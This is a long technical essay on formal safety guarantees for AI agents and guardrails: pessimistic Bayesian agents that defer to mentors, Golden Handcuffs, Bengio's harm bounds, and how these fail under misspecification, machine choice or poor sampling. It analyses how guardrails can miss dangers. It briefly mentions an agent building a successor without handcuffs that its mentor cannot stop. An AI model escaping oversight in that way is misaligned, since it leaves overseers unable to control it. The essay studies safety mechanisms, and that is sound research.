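A related quantity, the stopping probability, is the chance that a program made of random bits halts at exactly this moment. These probabilities add up to at most one over a whole history. At most a thousand moments can therefore have a stopping probability of 0.001 or more, however long the agent lives, so few moments can count as very novel.

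The safety proof constructs hypotheses from halting programs. It takes any hypothesis that fits the history, runs a halting program alongside it, and sets every reward to −L once the program halts. This modified twin fits the history equally well until that moment. Every hypothesis in the average has such twins, so the twins' combined share of the posterior depends on the halting programs and hardly at all on which hypotheses have the most weight. If the stopping probability is high enough, this share is large enough to lower the expected value to −1, and the mentor takes over.

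For an event E that a program can recognize, let K(E) be the length of the shortest program that does so. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent never causes E before a mentor does if

L ≥ 2<sup>K(E) + C</sup>

where C is a constant that depends on the programming language. If K(E) + C is 30 bits, L has to be at least about 10<sup>9</sup>. At 100 bits, it has to be about 10<sup>30</sup>.

The condition does not depend on the complexity of the environment, an advantage over the 2020 agent. Cohen and Hutter need a particular event-penalty model to be in the plausible set, and that model's weight depends on the true hypothesis's weight. If the true hypothesis takes 100 bits to describe instead of 20, their 1 − β has to be about 10<sup>24</sup> times smaller, but L stays the same. The Golden Handcuffs guarantee also has no failure probability, because it holds for every possible history.

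Protection also continues for a while after a mentor has caused the event E. If L is a thousand times larger than the condition requires, the agent cannot be responsible for any of the first 36 occurrences. In the 2020 design, a single harmless occurrence can remove the protection.

### What a large L costs

The agent has to learn that its usual activities do not bring −L, and a larger L makes this take longer. As long as the true rewards never fall below zero, Ebtekar and Cohen bound the expected number of steps on which the agent yields for safety:

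expected number of safety deferrals ≤ L ÷ (1 − γ) × ln(1 ÷ prior weight of the true hypothesis)

Here the complexity of the environment does matter, but only through a logarithm. With L at 10<sup>9</sup>, a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a true hypothesis of 100 bits, the bound is

10<sup>9</sup> × 100 × 69.3 ≈ 7 × 10<sup>12</sup>

At one step per second, this would be about 220,000 years of deferring. This is an upper bound, and the real number could be far smaller, but the theory gives no reason to expect a number that a human mentor could manage. Each additional bit in the description of E doubles both L and the bound.

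The agent also hands control to its mentors at random so that it can learn what they know. At step t it does so with probability t<sup>−1/3</sup>, and a randomly chosen mentor then acts for ln(t) ÷ (6(1 − γ)) steps. These stretches must get longer over time because a mentor's strategy may bring benefits only after many steps. With γ at 0.99, mentors are in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step, 26% around the billionth and 4% around the trillionth. The share goes to zero, as Ebtekar and Cohen say, but it would take much longer than a human mentor's career to become small.

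In return, they get a bound on how fast the agent learns, which Cohen and Hutter did not have. The agent's regret is of order T<sup>2/3+ε</sup> for any positive ε. More precisely, the number of steps, among the first T, at which some regularly used mentor would do noticeably better from that point on grows more slowly than T<sup>2/3+ε</sup>. Ignoring constants and ε, this is about 10,000 of the first million steps and a million of the first billion.

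The constants matter, though, because the leading term of the bound grows with the square of L. With L at 10<sup>9</sup>, a single mentor and a true hypothesis of 100 bits, the bound becomes informative only after more than 10<sup>61</sup> steps. So the two theorems are hard to use together, since the safety theorem requires a huge L, which makes the capability theorem uninformative over any realistic lifetime.

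Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge several other problems. The agent is not computable. It does not distinguish good novelty from bad, so it may refuse to achieve anything that its mentors could not. The guarantee helps only if the mentors never cause the bad event, even when they take over in a situation that another policy created. The agent might build a successor without handcuffs, which a mentor may be unable to stop. They say only experiments can show whether designers could tune L to be both safe and useful.

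### Where the two rules differ

Averaging fails for the imitator and works for Golden Handcuffs, even though both proofs use the same kind of twin. In the imitator, a twin with a weight of 2<sup>−30</sup> permits an action, and the KL penalty depends on the logarithm of that weight, so it is only 30 bits. In Golden Handcuffs, a twin with the same weight gives the agent a reason to hold back, and the agent multiplies the weight by a loss of 2<sup>30</sup> or more. The KL result is therefore an argument against averaging to decide what is permitted, but not against averaging over possible losses.

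Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0.5 or a risky one. The risky option is worth −L under one hypothesis and 1 under all the others. The averaging agent avoids the risk if the weight of the bad hypothesis is above 0.5 ÷ (L + 1). A worst-case agent with a cut-off of 0.01 avoids it if that weight is above 0.01.

| Weight of the bad hypothesis | Average, L = 10 | Average, L = 1,000 | Average, L = 1,000,000 | Worst case, cut-off 0.01 |
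|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | avoid | avoid | avoid | avoid |
| 0.02 | accept | avoid | avoid | avoid |
| 0.001 | accept | avoid | avoid | accept |
| 0.00001 | accept | accept | avoid | accept |

An averaging agent disregards a hypothesis with a small weight unless the loss under it is large enough to compensate. A worst-case agent ignores differences in weight among the hypotheses in its plausible set, along with everything outside the set. Both designs contain a threshold, so designers who choose the average must still decide, through their choice of L, how improbable a disaster must be before the agent may ignore it.

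The rules differ more when many hypotheses predict the same disaster. Suppose a thousand hypotheses do, each with a weight of 0.00001, for a total of 0.01. An averaging agent with L at 1,000 adds up the weights and avoids the risk. A worst-case agent with a cut-off of 0.01 considers each hypothesis separately, excludes them all, and accepts the risk. This could easily matter in practice, because the same danger can often be described in many slightly different ways, and a class with more detailed hypotheses splits the weight among more of them.

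A worst-case agent has the advantage over an averaging agent when the weights are unreliable. A hypothesis has the same effect on a worst-case agent whether its weight is 0.02 or 0.2, so a tenfold error between these figures changes nothing. Whether an averaging agent with L at 10<sup>9</sup> acts or defers to a mentor depends on whether the chance of disaster is one in a billion or three in a billion. A practical averaging system would need to estimate probabilities at that scale, with almost no experience to check them against.

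A worst-case agent also needs to know only that a disaster is worse than the alternative, whereas an averaging agent needs a figure for how bad it is. In Golden Handcuffs that figure, L, doesn't measure any actual harm. Designers choose it to offset the small prior weight of complicated hypotheses. The agent is still an ordinary maximizer of expected value, but its pessimism comes from the reward scale.

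An expected value can also be a worst case. In the theory of universal artificial intelligence, which studies agents that consider every computable environment, a hypothesis may give the possible next observations a total probability below one, say 0.95. The traditional reading is that the agent dies with probability 0.05. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose reading the missing 0.05 as ignorance. They value such a hypothesis with the Choquet integral, which assigns the missing probability to the worst outcome. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that a version of their agent does this too, if −L is the value of an undefined reward. The agent's expected value is then also the minimum over all the ways of filling in the missing probability. Wyeth and Hutter add that ignorance of this kind doesn't in itself justify pessimism.

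### Plans that do not last

A worst-case agent can make a plan and then abandon it after an observation that the plan already accounted for. An agent that maximizes the posterior average, with a fixed model class and consistent discounting, does not do this, because if a plan has the highest expected value today, continuing it will still have the highest expected value after any observation the agent thought possible.

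A variation on Ellsberg's urn shows how the worst case differs from an average over hypotheses. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow balls in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the player wins $90. Otherwise, the player learns that it isn't yellow, has to guess whether it is red or black, and wins $90 if the guess is right.

Before the draw, the plan to name black wins on every black or yellow ball. There are exactly 60 of these, so the plan is worth $60 whatever the mixture. The plan to name red wins on red and yellow balls, of which there may be only 30, so its worst-case value is $30. A worst-case player therefore plans to name black. But once the player hears that the ball is not yellow, naming black has a worst-case value of zero, because there may be no black balls. Naming red is still worth at least $30, so the player switches.

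The player switches even though nothing surprising has happened. The mixture with no black balls didn't hurt the original plan because it has the most yellow balls, but learning that the ball isn't yellow removed that compensation. The player ends up with a strategy worth $30 by the standard applied at the start, instead of the $60 that was available. Someone who foresaw the switch would pay up to $30 in advance to prevent it.

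*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2021) credits Sarin and Wakker (1998) and Epstein and Schneider (2003) with showing that a maxmin decision-maker is consistent over time exactly when the set of probability distributions is rectangular. In this setting, a set is rectangular if it contains every distribution that combines one member's probabilities for the next observation with other members' probabilities for what follows each observation. Iyengar's planners needed a similar property.

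If a set is not rectangular, one can enlarge it until it is. Bastianello and colleagues describe this as adding experts to a panel until the panel forms the smallest rectangular set that contains the original. *Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors* (Ceron and Vergopoulos, 2020) gives axioms under which a decision-maker constructs the same enlarged set.

The urn shows the drawback of this. One mixture has no yellow balls, and another has no black ones. Combining the first one's probabilities for the draw with the second one's probabilities for what follows gives a hypothesis in which every ball is red, which the player knows is false because only 30 of the 90 are. With that hypothesis in the set, the plan to name black is worth nothing in the worst case, so the player plans to name red from the start and sticks to it. The player is now consistent, but has given up a guaranteed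 $60 because of a false hypothesis.

Cohen and Hutter's plausible set does not include such combinations, so their agent can change its mind as the player does. The more cautious algorithm in their appendix resembles planning with the enlarged set.

Even a rectangular set would not make their agent fully consistent, because the theorem assumes that the decision-maker keeps every distribution in the set and updates each one by Bayes' rule. But a plausible set gains and loses members as their weights cross the cut-off. In the guardrail example with β at 0.95, the agent chooses the bold plan because hypothesis D is outside the set. If the next few observations raise D's weight from 0.02 to 0.06, D enters the set, and the agent may stop halfway through the plan. Stopping is often sensible when evidence of danger grows, but it can be worse than either finishing or never starting, as it can be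 for a pedestrian crossing a road.

This does not undermine Cohen and Hutter's theorems, which are about what the agent does at each step, not whether it keeps to a plan. Their agent evaluates each policy as if it would follow that policy forever, so it has no reason to give anything up to commit itself to one. The harm is wasted effort and half-finished plans, which their asymptotic results do not measure.

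Golden Handcuffs avoids shifting worst cases because it averages over hypotheses, but its plans can still be interrupted. The part of the agent that maximizes reward plans as if it would never yield to a mentor, though it sometimes does. When it yields, a competent person takes control and can decide how to finish. A guardrail based on a plausible set has no such person to take over unless designers add one. It could let a robot lift a heavy load and then, after a hypothesis crosses the cut-off, reject every way of putting the load down.

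## When the true hypothesis is missing from the model class

Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by its likelihood, so a hypothesis that starts with zero weight stays at zero, however well it would have predicted the data. The other weights still sum to one, so nothing in the posterior shows that the true hypothesis is missing, and the system can become extremely confident in a wrong one.

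If the true hypothesis is missing from the model class, its prior weight is zero. The posterior floor is a fraction of that weight, so it is also zero and offers no protection. More computing power doesn't help either. Bengio stresses that extra computation alone can bring a system's estimates closer to the exact posterior, but that posterior is still wrong if the class lacks the truth.

### Two wrong coins

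Bengio and colleagues give an example in an appendix to their harm bounds. Someone tosses a fair coin, but the system gives prior weight only to two biased coins. One lands heads with some probability p above one half, the other with probability 1 − p, and each has a prior weight of 0.5. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of the heads-biased coin by p ÷ (1 − p), and every tail divides them by the same number. Because the real coin is fair, the logarithm of the odds is equally likely to move up or down by the same amount at each toss. This random walk passes every level infinitely often, so each biased coin's weight keeps coming arbitrarily close to both one and zero, and the posterior never settles.

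Let p be 0.8, so that each surplus head multiplies the odds by four. Suppose an action causes harm exactly when the coin lands heads, which gives it a true probability of harm of 0.5. A guardrail with α at 0.01 would estimate that probability as follows:

| Heads minus tails so far | Weight of the 0.8 coin | Weight of the 0.2 coin | Estimated probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.8 |
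| +2 | 0.941 | 0.059 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.8 |
| −2 | 0.059 | 0.941 | 0.8 |
| −4 | 0.004 | 0.996 | 0.2 |

Taking the worst case works as long as both coins are in the plausible set. But after 10,000 tosses, the surplus of heads or tails is typically around 100, and there is about a 49% chance that tails lead by four or more. If they do, the guardrail estimates the harm at 0.2 and would allow the action at a threshold of 0.3.

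Lowering α normally makes a guardrail safer, but here it only delays the failure, even with data as simple as independent tosses of a single coin. With α at 10<sup>−12</sup>, the estimate still has about a 42% chance of being too low after 10,000 tosses, and that chance climbs back to 49% after a million.

### The closest hypothesis can be the dangerous one

Bengio and colleagues mention that when the data are i.i.d. and the true hypothesis is missing, the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from it can take its place, and their combined posterior weight converges to one. This holds trivially in the coin example, since the two coins are equally close to the fair one and share all the weight from the start.

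The paper doesn't prove the fallback. Doob's theorem, which supports the original result, assumes that the true hypothesis was drawn from the prior, so it doesn't apply here. The law of large numbers is enough to prove the fallback for a finite class, but an infinite class may have no closest member. For example, if the true coin is fair and the class consists of coins that land heads with probability 1/2 + 1/3, 1/2 + 1/4, 1/2 + 1/5 and so on, then each coin in the class is closer to the true one than the coin before it, so none is closest.

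Even when the fallback holds, it guarantees little about harm. If we replace the true hypothesis with a single closest one in the proof of the i.i.d. harm bound, the proof shows that the estimate is eventually at least as high as the closest hypothesis's probability of harm, which may be much lower than the true probability.

Suppose a robot works during the day 99.9% of the time and at night the other 0.1%. The model class contains two hypotheses about accidents, both false.

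| | Accident rate by day | Accident rate at night | KL divergence from the truth, in nats per observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth (not in the class) | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hypothesis X | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0028 |
| Hypothesis Y | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.0162 |

X is closer to the truth, because the divergence is averaged over observations, nearly all of which come from the daytime. After 10,000 observations, the evidence favours X over Y by about 134 nats on average, or odds of 10<sup>58</sup> to 1. Y is then far below any cut-off that would leave the guardrail usable. By then the record typically includes ten nights and five night-time accidents, yet the guardrail puts the risk of working at night at one in a thousand.

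Misspecification can also make a system too cautious. If Y were the only hypothesis, the guardrail would overstate the daytime risk twentyfold. But closeness in KL divergence does not favour errors in the safe direction.

The result also depends on details a designer would hardly notice. If X gave a night-time accident a probability of 10<sup>−15</sup> instead of 0.001, its divergence would rise to 0.0166 and Y would win. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, explains that the penalty for an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability, which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a small change in how a model treats rare events can change what it learns. Jewson also points out that the posterior narrows at a rate that no longer matches its real error, so a 95% interval need not cover even the closest parameter value 95% of the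 time, and that collecting more data generally doesn't help, whereas it does help against a poor prior.

Fairly ordinary modeling mistakes can cause serious trouble for Bayesian inference. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) tested Bayesian linear regression on simulated data. The standard model assumes constant noise, but the noise in their data varied. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to models with more and more variables instead of settling on a good simple one. They also show that the standard theorems about convergence under misspecification don't apply to this model. Their regression has continuous parameters, so the result doesn't refute the remark about closest hypotheses in a countable class, but it is a good reason to want a proof.

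A common fix is to raise each likelihood to a power below one, called the learning rate, so that the weights respond less to the data. Grünwald and van Ommen's version, SafeBayes, learns the rate from the data, and they call its results on their examples "quite encouraging". For a pessimistic system, a fixed rate below one has the advantage of preserving the posterior floor if the true hypothesis is in the class. Each update still multiplies a rival's odds against the truth by at most one in expectation, so the share-price argument still applies.

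This delays the problem in the coin example. With a learning rate of 0.1 and α at 0.01, the estimate is too low about 37% of the time after 10,000 tosses, compared with 49% without the lower rate, but after a million tosses the figure is back to about 49%. In the robot example, X still comes to dominate, but ten times more slowly.

Jewson also reviews methods that replace the likelihood with another loss function. A designer could choose one that gives accidents more weight, so that Y beats X. But the scale of such a loss is arbitrary and needs calibration. The proof of the posterior floor also depends on likelihoods that cancel, so a general loss function would lose that guarantee.

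### How close is close enough

A hypothesis doesn't have to be exactly true for the floor to be useful. Suppose some hypothesis in the class never gives any complete history less than a thousandth of its true probability. Any event with probability ε under this hypothesis then has a true probability of at most 1,000ε. If the hypothesis were true, its weight would fall below δ times its prior with probability at most δ, so the true probability of this happening is at most 1,000δ. Designers can compensate by choosing a δ a thousand times smaller.

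Because the allowance covers the whole history, small errors accumulate and can exhaust it. If the real coin is fair and the hypothesis gives heads a probability of 0.51, a run of 342 tails uses up a factor of a thousand. If the hypothesis is wrong by only 10<sup>−20</sup>, the allowance lasts for more than 10<sup>20</sup> tosses.

A coin's bias is a real number, and most real numbers have no finite description, so every countable class omits the exact value of almost any physical quantity. Rounding to twenty decimal places adds about 66 bits per quantity and is accurate enough for any realistic run. But rounding doesn't help if a hypothesis leaves out something important, like the effect of darkness on a robot. Even a hypothesis that stays in the plausible set helps only if its estimate of harm is about right for the action being considered.

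### A class that contains every computable world

The most direct way to avoid misspecification is to use a class of all semicomputable models, which contains every world whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Cohen and Hutter therefore consider it innocuous to assume that such a class contains the true model. Bengio makes a similar argument for hypotheses written as programs of any length. On this view, designers need to know only that the world is computable, and simplicity weights let them give every program a prior above zero.

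A positive weight may be extremely small, though, and the cut-off has to be even smaller. The weights also depend on the reference machine, the universal computer whose programming language determines how long each description is.

The choice of universal machine matters surprisingly little for prediction. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that when the universal prior predicts a deterministic computable sequence, the length of the shortest program for the sequence limits the number of errors. Switching machines changes that length by at most a constant, roughly the size of a program that translates between the two. If the translator takes 200 bits, the limit rises by at most about 200 errors over an infinite run.

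For a cut-off on posterior weight, the same 200 bits amount to a factor of 10<sup>60</sup> in weight. A β or α that keeps the true hypothesis in the plausible set under one language may exclude it under another. Averaging doesn't avoid this dependence on the language. In the Golden Handcuffs design, the required loss L includes a language-dependent constant, so a 200-bit translator could multiply L by 10<sup>60</sup>.

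The choice of machine can also ruin an agent's behaviour permanently. AIXI is Hutter's idealized agent that maximizes expected reward, averaged over every semicomputable environment. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that some universal priors make AIXI misbehave drastically. For example, the shortest programs in some language might describe worlds where doing anything but sitting still ends all reward forever. An agent that starts with this prior sits still and never sees evidence against it, so it never changes its belief. This happens even though the true world is in the class and has positive weight throughout.

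Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, reply that the reference machine matters only when the data are short. A designer can prepend a large body of scientific knowledge to the data, after which predictions hardly depend on the machine. This is a good answer for a system that predicts what it will observe. It is much weaker for an agent evaluating an action nobody has tried, because hypotheses that agree about the whole record keep the ratio of their prior probabilities however long the record is. Scientific knowledge covers many actions the agent has never taken, but pessimistic designs exist mainly for the actions that knowledge doesn't cover.

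Another reply is to look for a natural machine, for example by requiring a short translator to and from some standard language. Leike points out in his thesis that this only moves the problem to choosing the standard language.

Exploration is the usual remedy for a bad prior. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) note in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that adding a good exploration method, such as Thompson sampling, can restore AIXI's eventual optimality. A pessimistic agent leaves exploration to its mentor, so it learns only what the mentor's actions reveal. Cohen and Hutter's agent will still eventually match its mentor despite a bad prior, because their theorem holds for any prior that gives the true hypothesis positive weight. But a bad prior can make the agent take much longer to get there, and it makes a safe β harder to choose.

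### An agent inside the world it models

A real agent runs on a computer that is part of the world, so a complete description of the world includes that computer. Any class with a limit on computation has trouble containing such a description. Suppose an agent runs a million hypotheses, each of which may use one second of computing time per step, for a total of a million seconds per step. A hypothesis that simulated the agent exactly would also need about a million seconds, far more than the one-second limit. Adding slower hypotheses to the class also slows the agent, so the gap remains. Researchers call the general problem embedded agency.

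A world-model in these designs takes the agent's actions as given, so it doesn't have to predict the agent's decisions, as long as the agent's computation affects the world only through those actions. The model does have to predict the result of that computation if another copy of the agent is running somewhere, or if somebody reads the agent's code and acts on what they expect it to do.

The problem is most acute when two such agents interact, because each needs a hypothesis about the other. An AIXI-like agent's class contains only environments that a program can approximate from below. The agents themselves are harder to compute than that, so an environment containing a second AIXI falls outside the first one's class. Game theorists say that players' priors have a grain of truth if each gives at least some weight to what the other player really does. Classes that contain the agents reasoning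 about them can be built using a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. This shows that the requirement is consistent, but it doesn't provide a practical system.

Any practical system has to use a smaller model class. Ebtekar and Cohen concede that even time-limited versions of their agent would be very slow. They hope that neural networks might serve instead, citing recent work that attributes the success of deep learning to how well it approximates universal prediction. Even if the approximation is good on average, a network may not give weight to the one hypothesis that matters for a particular danger.

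Limited computing power is one reason to expect misspecification. Bengio notes that the laws of quantum mechanics are short to write down but that no tractable exact calculation exists for more than a few atoms, so chemists use approximations. A system with limited computing time would have to do the same, and most of its usable hypotheses would therefore be, strictly speaking, false. They might still be accurate enough to predict the harms in question, but someone would have to show that. The simulated test of the 2024 guardrails can't show it, because the researchers drew the true hypothesis from the same 1,024 possibilities that the system considered.

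### Hypotheses that admit ignorance

Perhaps a hypothesis could cover the truth without specifying it exactly. Wyeth and Hutter take a step in this direction in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* by interpreting missing probability as ignorance, which lets a single hypothesis represent a set of distributions.

A hypothesis that assigns a probability of at least 0.45 to each of heads and tails, and leaves the remaining 0.10 open, covers every coin with a heads probability between 0.45 and 0.55, even one whose bias drifts within that range. If heads cause harm, the worst-case probability of harm is 0.55, which is a valid upper bound for a fair coin. Adding this hypothesis would solve the problem in the example with two wrong coins.

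Bayes' rule penalizes a hypothesis for leaving probability unassigned, because the likelihood counts only the probability that the hypothesis assigns. Suppose the real coin is fair, and two hypotheses describe biased coins that give one side 0.8 and the other 0.2. In the long run, the likelihood of each biased coin shrinks by a factor of about 0.4 per toss, the geometric mean of 0.8 and 0.2. A vague hypothesis that assigns 0.45 to each side and leaves 0.10 open therefore beats both. One that assigns 0.30 to each side and leaves 0.40 open also covers the truth, but it loses to the two biased coins even though both are wrong. So ordinary updating can discard a vague hypothesis that is correct.

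Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory and don't claim to have solved misspecification. Part of its interest is technical, since the new value function is easier to approximate than the usual one. But their idea also suggests that a solution might combine a class of cautious, incomplete hypotheses with an update rule that penalizes them less heavily for what they leave open.

### Theories written as sentences

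Bengio's own plan relies more on human knowledge than on universal computers. The simplicity prior in his February 2024 essay would measure a theory's length in a language that can draw on everything people have written. A published theory would have a short description, because a reference to it would be enough.

Pointing to a theory in an existing paper, instead of spelling it out, could increase its prior weight enormously. Picking out one of 100 million papers takes about 27 bits, which gives a weight of around 7 × 10<sup>−9</sup>, while a theory spelled out in a thousand characters has a weight of around 10<sup>−2408</sup>. This shortcut works only because the language already contains the library, so using it amounts to choosing a reference machine, probably a sensible one. In their 2025 Scientist AI proposal, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that how to choose the language is "an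 important question", and they leave open whether the Bayesian approach is neutral enough between theories.

Human knowledge would protect against dangers people already understand. Bengio argues that if a published theory fits the data and predicts harm, the system should predict the harm too. He describes the target as the correct hypothesis, or at least the best one a human could conceive by combining existing ideas. The committee argument requires the correct hypothesis, because the best conceivable one may give no warning of a danger that no human theory covers. Cohen and Hutter built their agent to handle such dangers.

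A hypothesis written as a sentence has no likelihood until something turns its words into probabilities. Suppose the hypothesis is "the valve usually sticks in cold weather", and the valve stuck on 12 of 20 cold days. The data are about 500 times more likely if "usually" means a probability of 0.6 than if it means 0.9. After 200 cold days with the same proportion, the ratio is about 10<sup>27</sup>. Whether the hypothesis is plausible therefore depends on how its words are turned into numbers, and any mistake in that step is a mistake in the hypothesis.

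As with descriptions of harm, Bengio would have the system weigh the possible interpretations of a sentence, where each interpretation is a formal statement about random variables. This handles vague words like "usually" quite well, because the system can use data to pick out the best interpretation. The original condition then applies to the interpretations, and if none of them is right, the system is in the same position as with the two wrong coins.

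Most useful sentences also describe only part of the world. A theory about valves predicts nothing about deliveries or the weather, but Bayes' rule requires a probability for all the data. Bengio and colleagues expect complete theories to be too large to compute with in practice, and they list finding bounds based on partial theories as an open problem. They compare partial theories to the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong. A solution might remove the need to give weight to a single correct model of everything.

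Partial theories are easy to compare if they cover the same observations, because the system can use the same default model for everything else and its contribution cancels. It doesn't cancel when one theory covers twenty cold days and another covers a thousand deliveries, so which looks more plausible depends on how well the default model predicts the valves and the deliveries. A theory that covers very little may also be almost impossible to refute.

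Being able to express an idea is different from giving it weight. A language model gives nearly every sentence some probability, because it gives some probability to every possible next word. But this is the probability that the sentence would appear in text, so a popular myth can get a higher probability than a true warning that nobody has published. The proofs require a prior weight for the theory as an account of the world, and a likelihood that lets evidence raise or lower that weight. A description language can provide the prior for every sentence at once, but not the likelihoods.

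### Whether the assumption carries the guarantee

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned and undated note on the forum LessWrong, argues that the harm bounds depend mostly on the condition on the model class. LessWrong's automated system rejected the draft under a rule against text written or edited with language models. The argument is still worth considering because it is a clear statement of a natural objection.

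According to the note, many formal safety arguments prove that a system is safe within some boundary and then need a way to enforce that boundary. Here the boundary is the condition that the true hypothesis has positive prior weight. Checking this condition would require verifying that the system's hypotheses describe the world well enough wherever harm is possible, which the note regards as the original safety problem restated. It therefore calls the condition and the guarantee "co-circular". It also claims that there is no fallback if the condition fails. The note praises Bengio and colleagues for stating the condition openly and treats the gap as a research problem, not a refutation.

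The claim about fallbacks is too strong because it doesn't account for the remark about closest hypotheses. That remark offers little comfort, but the floor does degrade gradually when some hypothesis is close enough over the whole history. The charge of circularity is also too strong. If a committee is large and varied, we can have good reason to believe it includes an expert without knowing who the expert is. Similarly, the breadth of a model class can be evidence that it contains the true hypothesis, without anyone having to judge each action first.

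A broad class makes the condition easy to believe, but it also makes the prior weight of the truth tiny. The cut-off then has to be so low that the guardrail may reject nearly everything. A narrow class allows a practical cut-off, but the condition becomes hard to believe. This is a stronger form of the objection, and nobody has answered it for the harm bounds.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers treat numerical predictions about real-world systems as estimates, not guarantees. The same applies to δ. Suppose designers are 90% confident that the true hypothesis is in the class with at least the prior weight they assumed. With δ at 0.01, the bound on harm could fail with a probability of up to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 11%. Reducing δ to 0.0001 lowers this only to about 10%, because the designers' 10% doubt about the class and prior weight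 remains.

A different design, by Ebtekar and Cohen, offers the strongest answer to the problem of a missing true hypothesis. They assume that the true environment is in their agent's model class, and their performance bound depends on the weight the agent gives that environment, but their safety proof doesn't use that assumption. The pessimistic twins in the proof can come from any hypothesis that fits the history, true or false, so the agent yields to a mentor at sufficiently novel moments even if all its hypotheses about the world are wrong.

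Similar reasoning works for Cohen and Hutter's agent. Any hypothesis in a suitable class has an event-penalty version, and the agent avoids causing the event as long as one such version is in the plausible set, whether or not the original hypothesis is true. With 1 − β at 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup> and an event that takes ten extra bits to describe, a posterior weight above about 0.005 on any one hypothesis is enough, and the agent could check this as it runs. Cohen and Hutter need the true hypothesis in the class only to show in advance that the weights will stay high enough. In the example with two wrong coins, one coin always has a weight of at least 0.5, so this protection would last even though the posterior never settles.

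These arguments rely on assumptions about the design instead of an assumption about the world. The class must contain the penalty versions, which designers can ensure when they build it, and a short enough program must be able to recognize the disaster. The mentor must also avoid causing it. The result is a limit on unprecedented events, but not an estimate of the probability of harm. A harm guardrail could use the same method by adding, for each hypothesis, versions that predict harm the first time a simple event occurs. It would then reject harmless new events along with harmful ones, and without a mentor to try them first, it could not learn to tell them apart.

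## When the sampler misses a hypothesis that matters

A hypothesis can belong to the model class and keep substantial posterior weight, yet not affect a decision because the system's search never finds it. Cohen and Hutter's theorems and the harm bounds assume an exact posterior, which includes every plausible hypothesis. A practical system could use only the hypotheses its search returns. Bengio and colleagues avoided this problem in their simulated test, which had only 1,024 hypotheses, few enough for a computer to evaluate them all.

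### How many samples it takes

The simplest search draws hypotheses at random, each with a probability equal to its posterior weight, and takes the highest probability of harm among those it has drawn. A hypothesis with weight p is missing from n independent draws with probability

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

In the guardrail example, hypothesis D has a weight of 0.02 and gives the action a 0.90 probability of harm. The system needs 228 samples to have a 99% chance of drawing D at least once. This number grows in inverse proportion to the weight, which is a problem because the theorems require cut-offs low enough to include hypotheses with very small weights.

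| Posterior weight | Where the weight comes from | Samples for a 99% chance of a draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | hypothesis D | 228 |
| 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 1 − β for a ten-bit event, if the true hypothesis has a weight of 0.5 | about 920,000 |
| 10<sup>−6</sup> | one in a million | about 4.6 million |
| 9 × 10<sup>−12</sup> | 1 − β for a ten-bit event, if the true hypothesis has a weight of 2<sup>−20</sup> | about 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> |
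| 8 × 10<sup>−33</sup> | the cut-off for a true hypothesis of 100 bits, with δ at 0.01 | about 6 × 10<sup>32</sup> |

At a billion samples a second, the last row would take about 18 quadrillion years. So a designer who lowers the cut-off to protect the true hypothesis also admits hypotheses that random sampling will practically never find.

A guardrail only needs to find one plausible hypothesis that predicts enough harm to reject the action, so the number of samples it needs depends on the combined weight of all such hypotheses. If their combined weight is 0.01, 459 samples give a 99% chance of drawing at least one, however small each weight is.

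These figures assume exact sampling. If the sampler gives D a probability of 0.0002 instead of 0.02, the number of samples needed rises from 228 to about 23,000. If it gives D no probability at all, it will never draw D, however many samples it takes.

### A good approximation with a bad worst case

Suppose a sampler never returns D but draws A, B and C in the correct proportions. It then gives them probabilities of about 0.714, 0.204 and 0.082, instead of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.08. By the usual measures, this is an excellent approximation. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, is 0.02. The reverse KL divergence, which averages over the sampler's draws, is −ln 0.98, or about 0.02 nats.

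A sampler can be good enough for estimating the posterior average and still be useless for finding the worst case. Here the average falls only from 0.067 to 0.050, and it can never change by more than the total variation distance, because a probability of harm lies between 0 and 1. But the worst case falls from 0.90 to 0.40, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would now allow the action.

Averaging loses this advantage when the possible loss is very large. In the Golden Handcuffs design, with L set to 10<sup>9</sup>, a missing hypothesis with a weight of one in a million can change an expected value by 1,000.

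Missing D can also make the agent exclude hypotheses that the search did find. With β at 0.91, A and B cover only 0.90, so Cohen and Hutter's agent also includes C. If D is missing, A and B appear to cover about 0.918, so the agent stops before adding C. The relative cut-off in the harm bounds compares each hypothesis only with those ranked at or above it, so a missing hypothesis can make this rule keep more of the others but never fewer.

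Developers often judge a sampler by its effective sample size, a score based on the ratio of each draw's true weight to the probability that the sampler gave it. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when this ratio is the same for every draw. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Xu, 2026) proves that a sampler which reproduces part of a distribution exactly and omits the rest always scores 1. In one test on a distribution with eight separate clusters, a sampler built to cover just one of them scored about 0.99 while missing 87% of the probability. Trained networks that covered two of the eight clusters scored between 0.91 and 0.97 while missing 78–87%.

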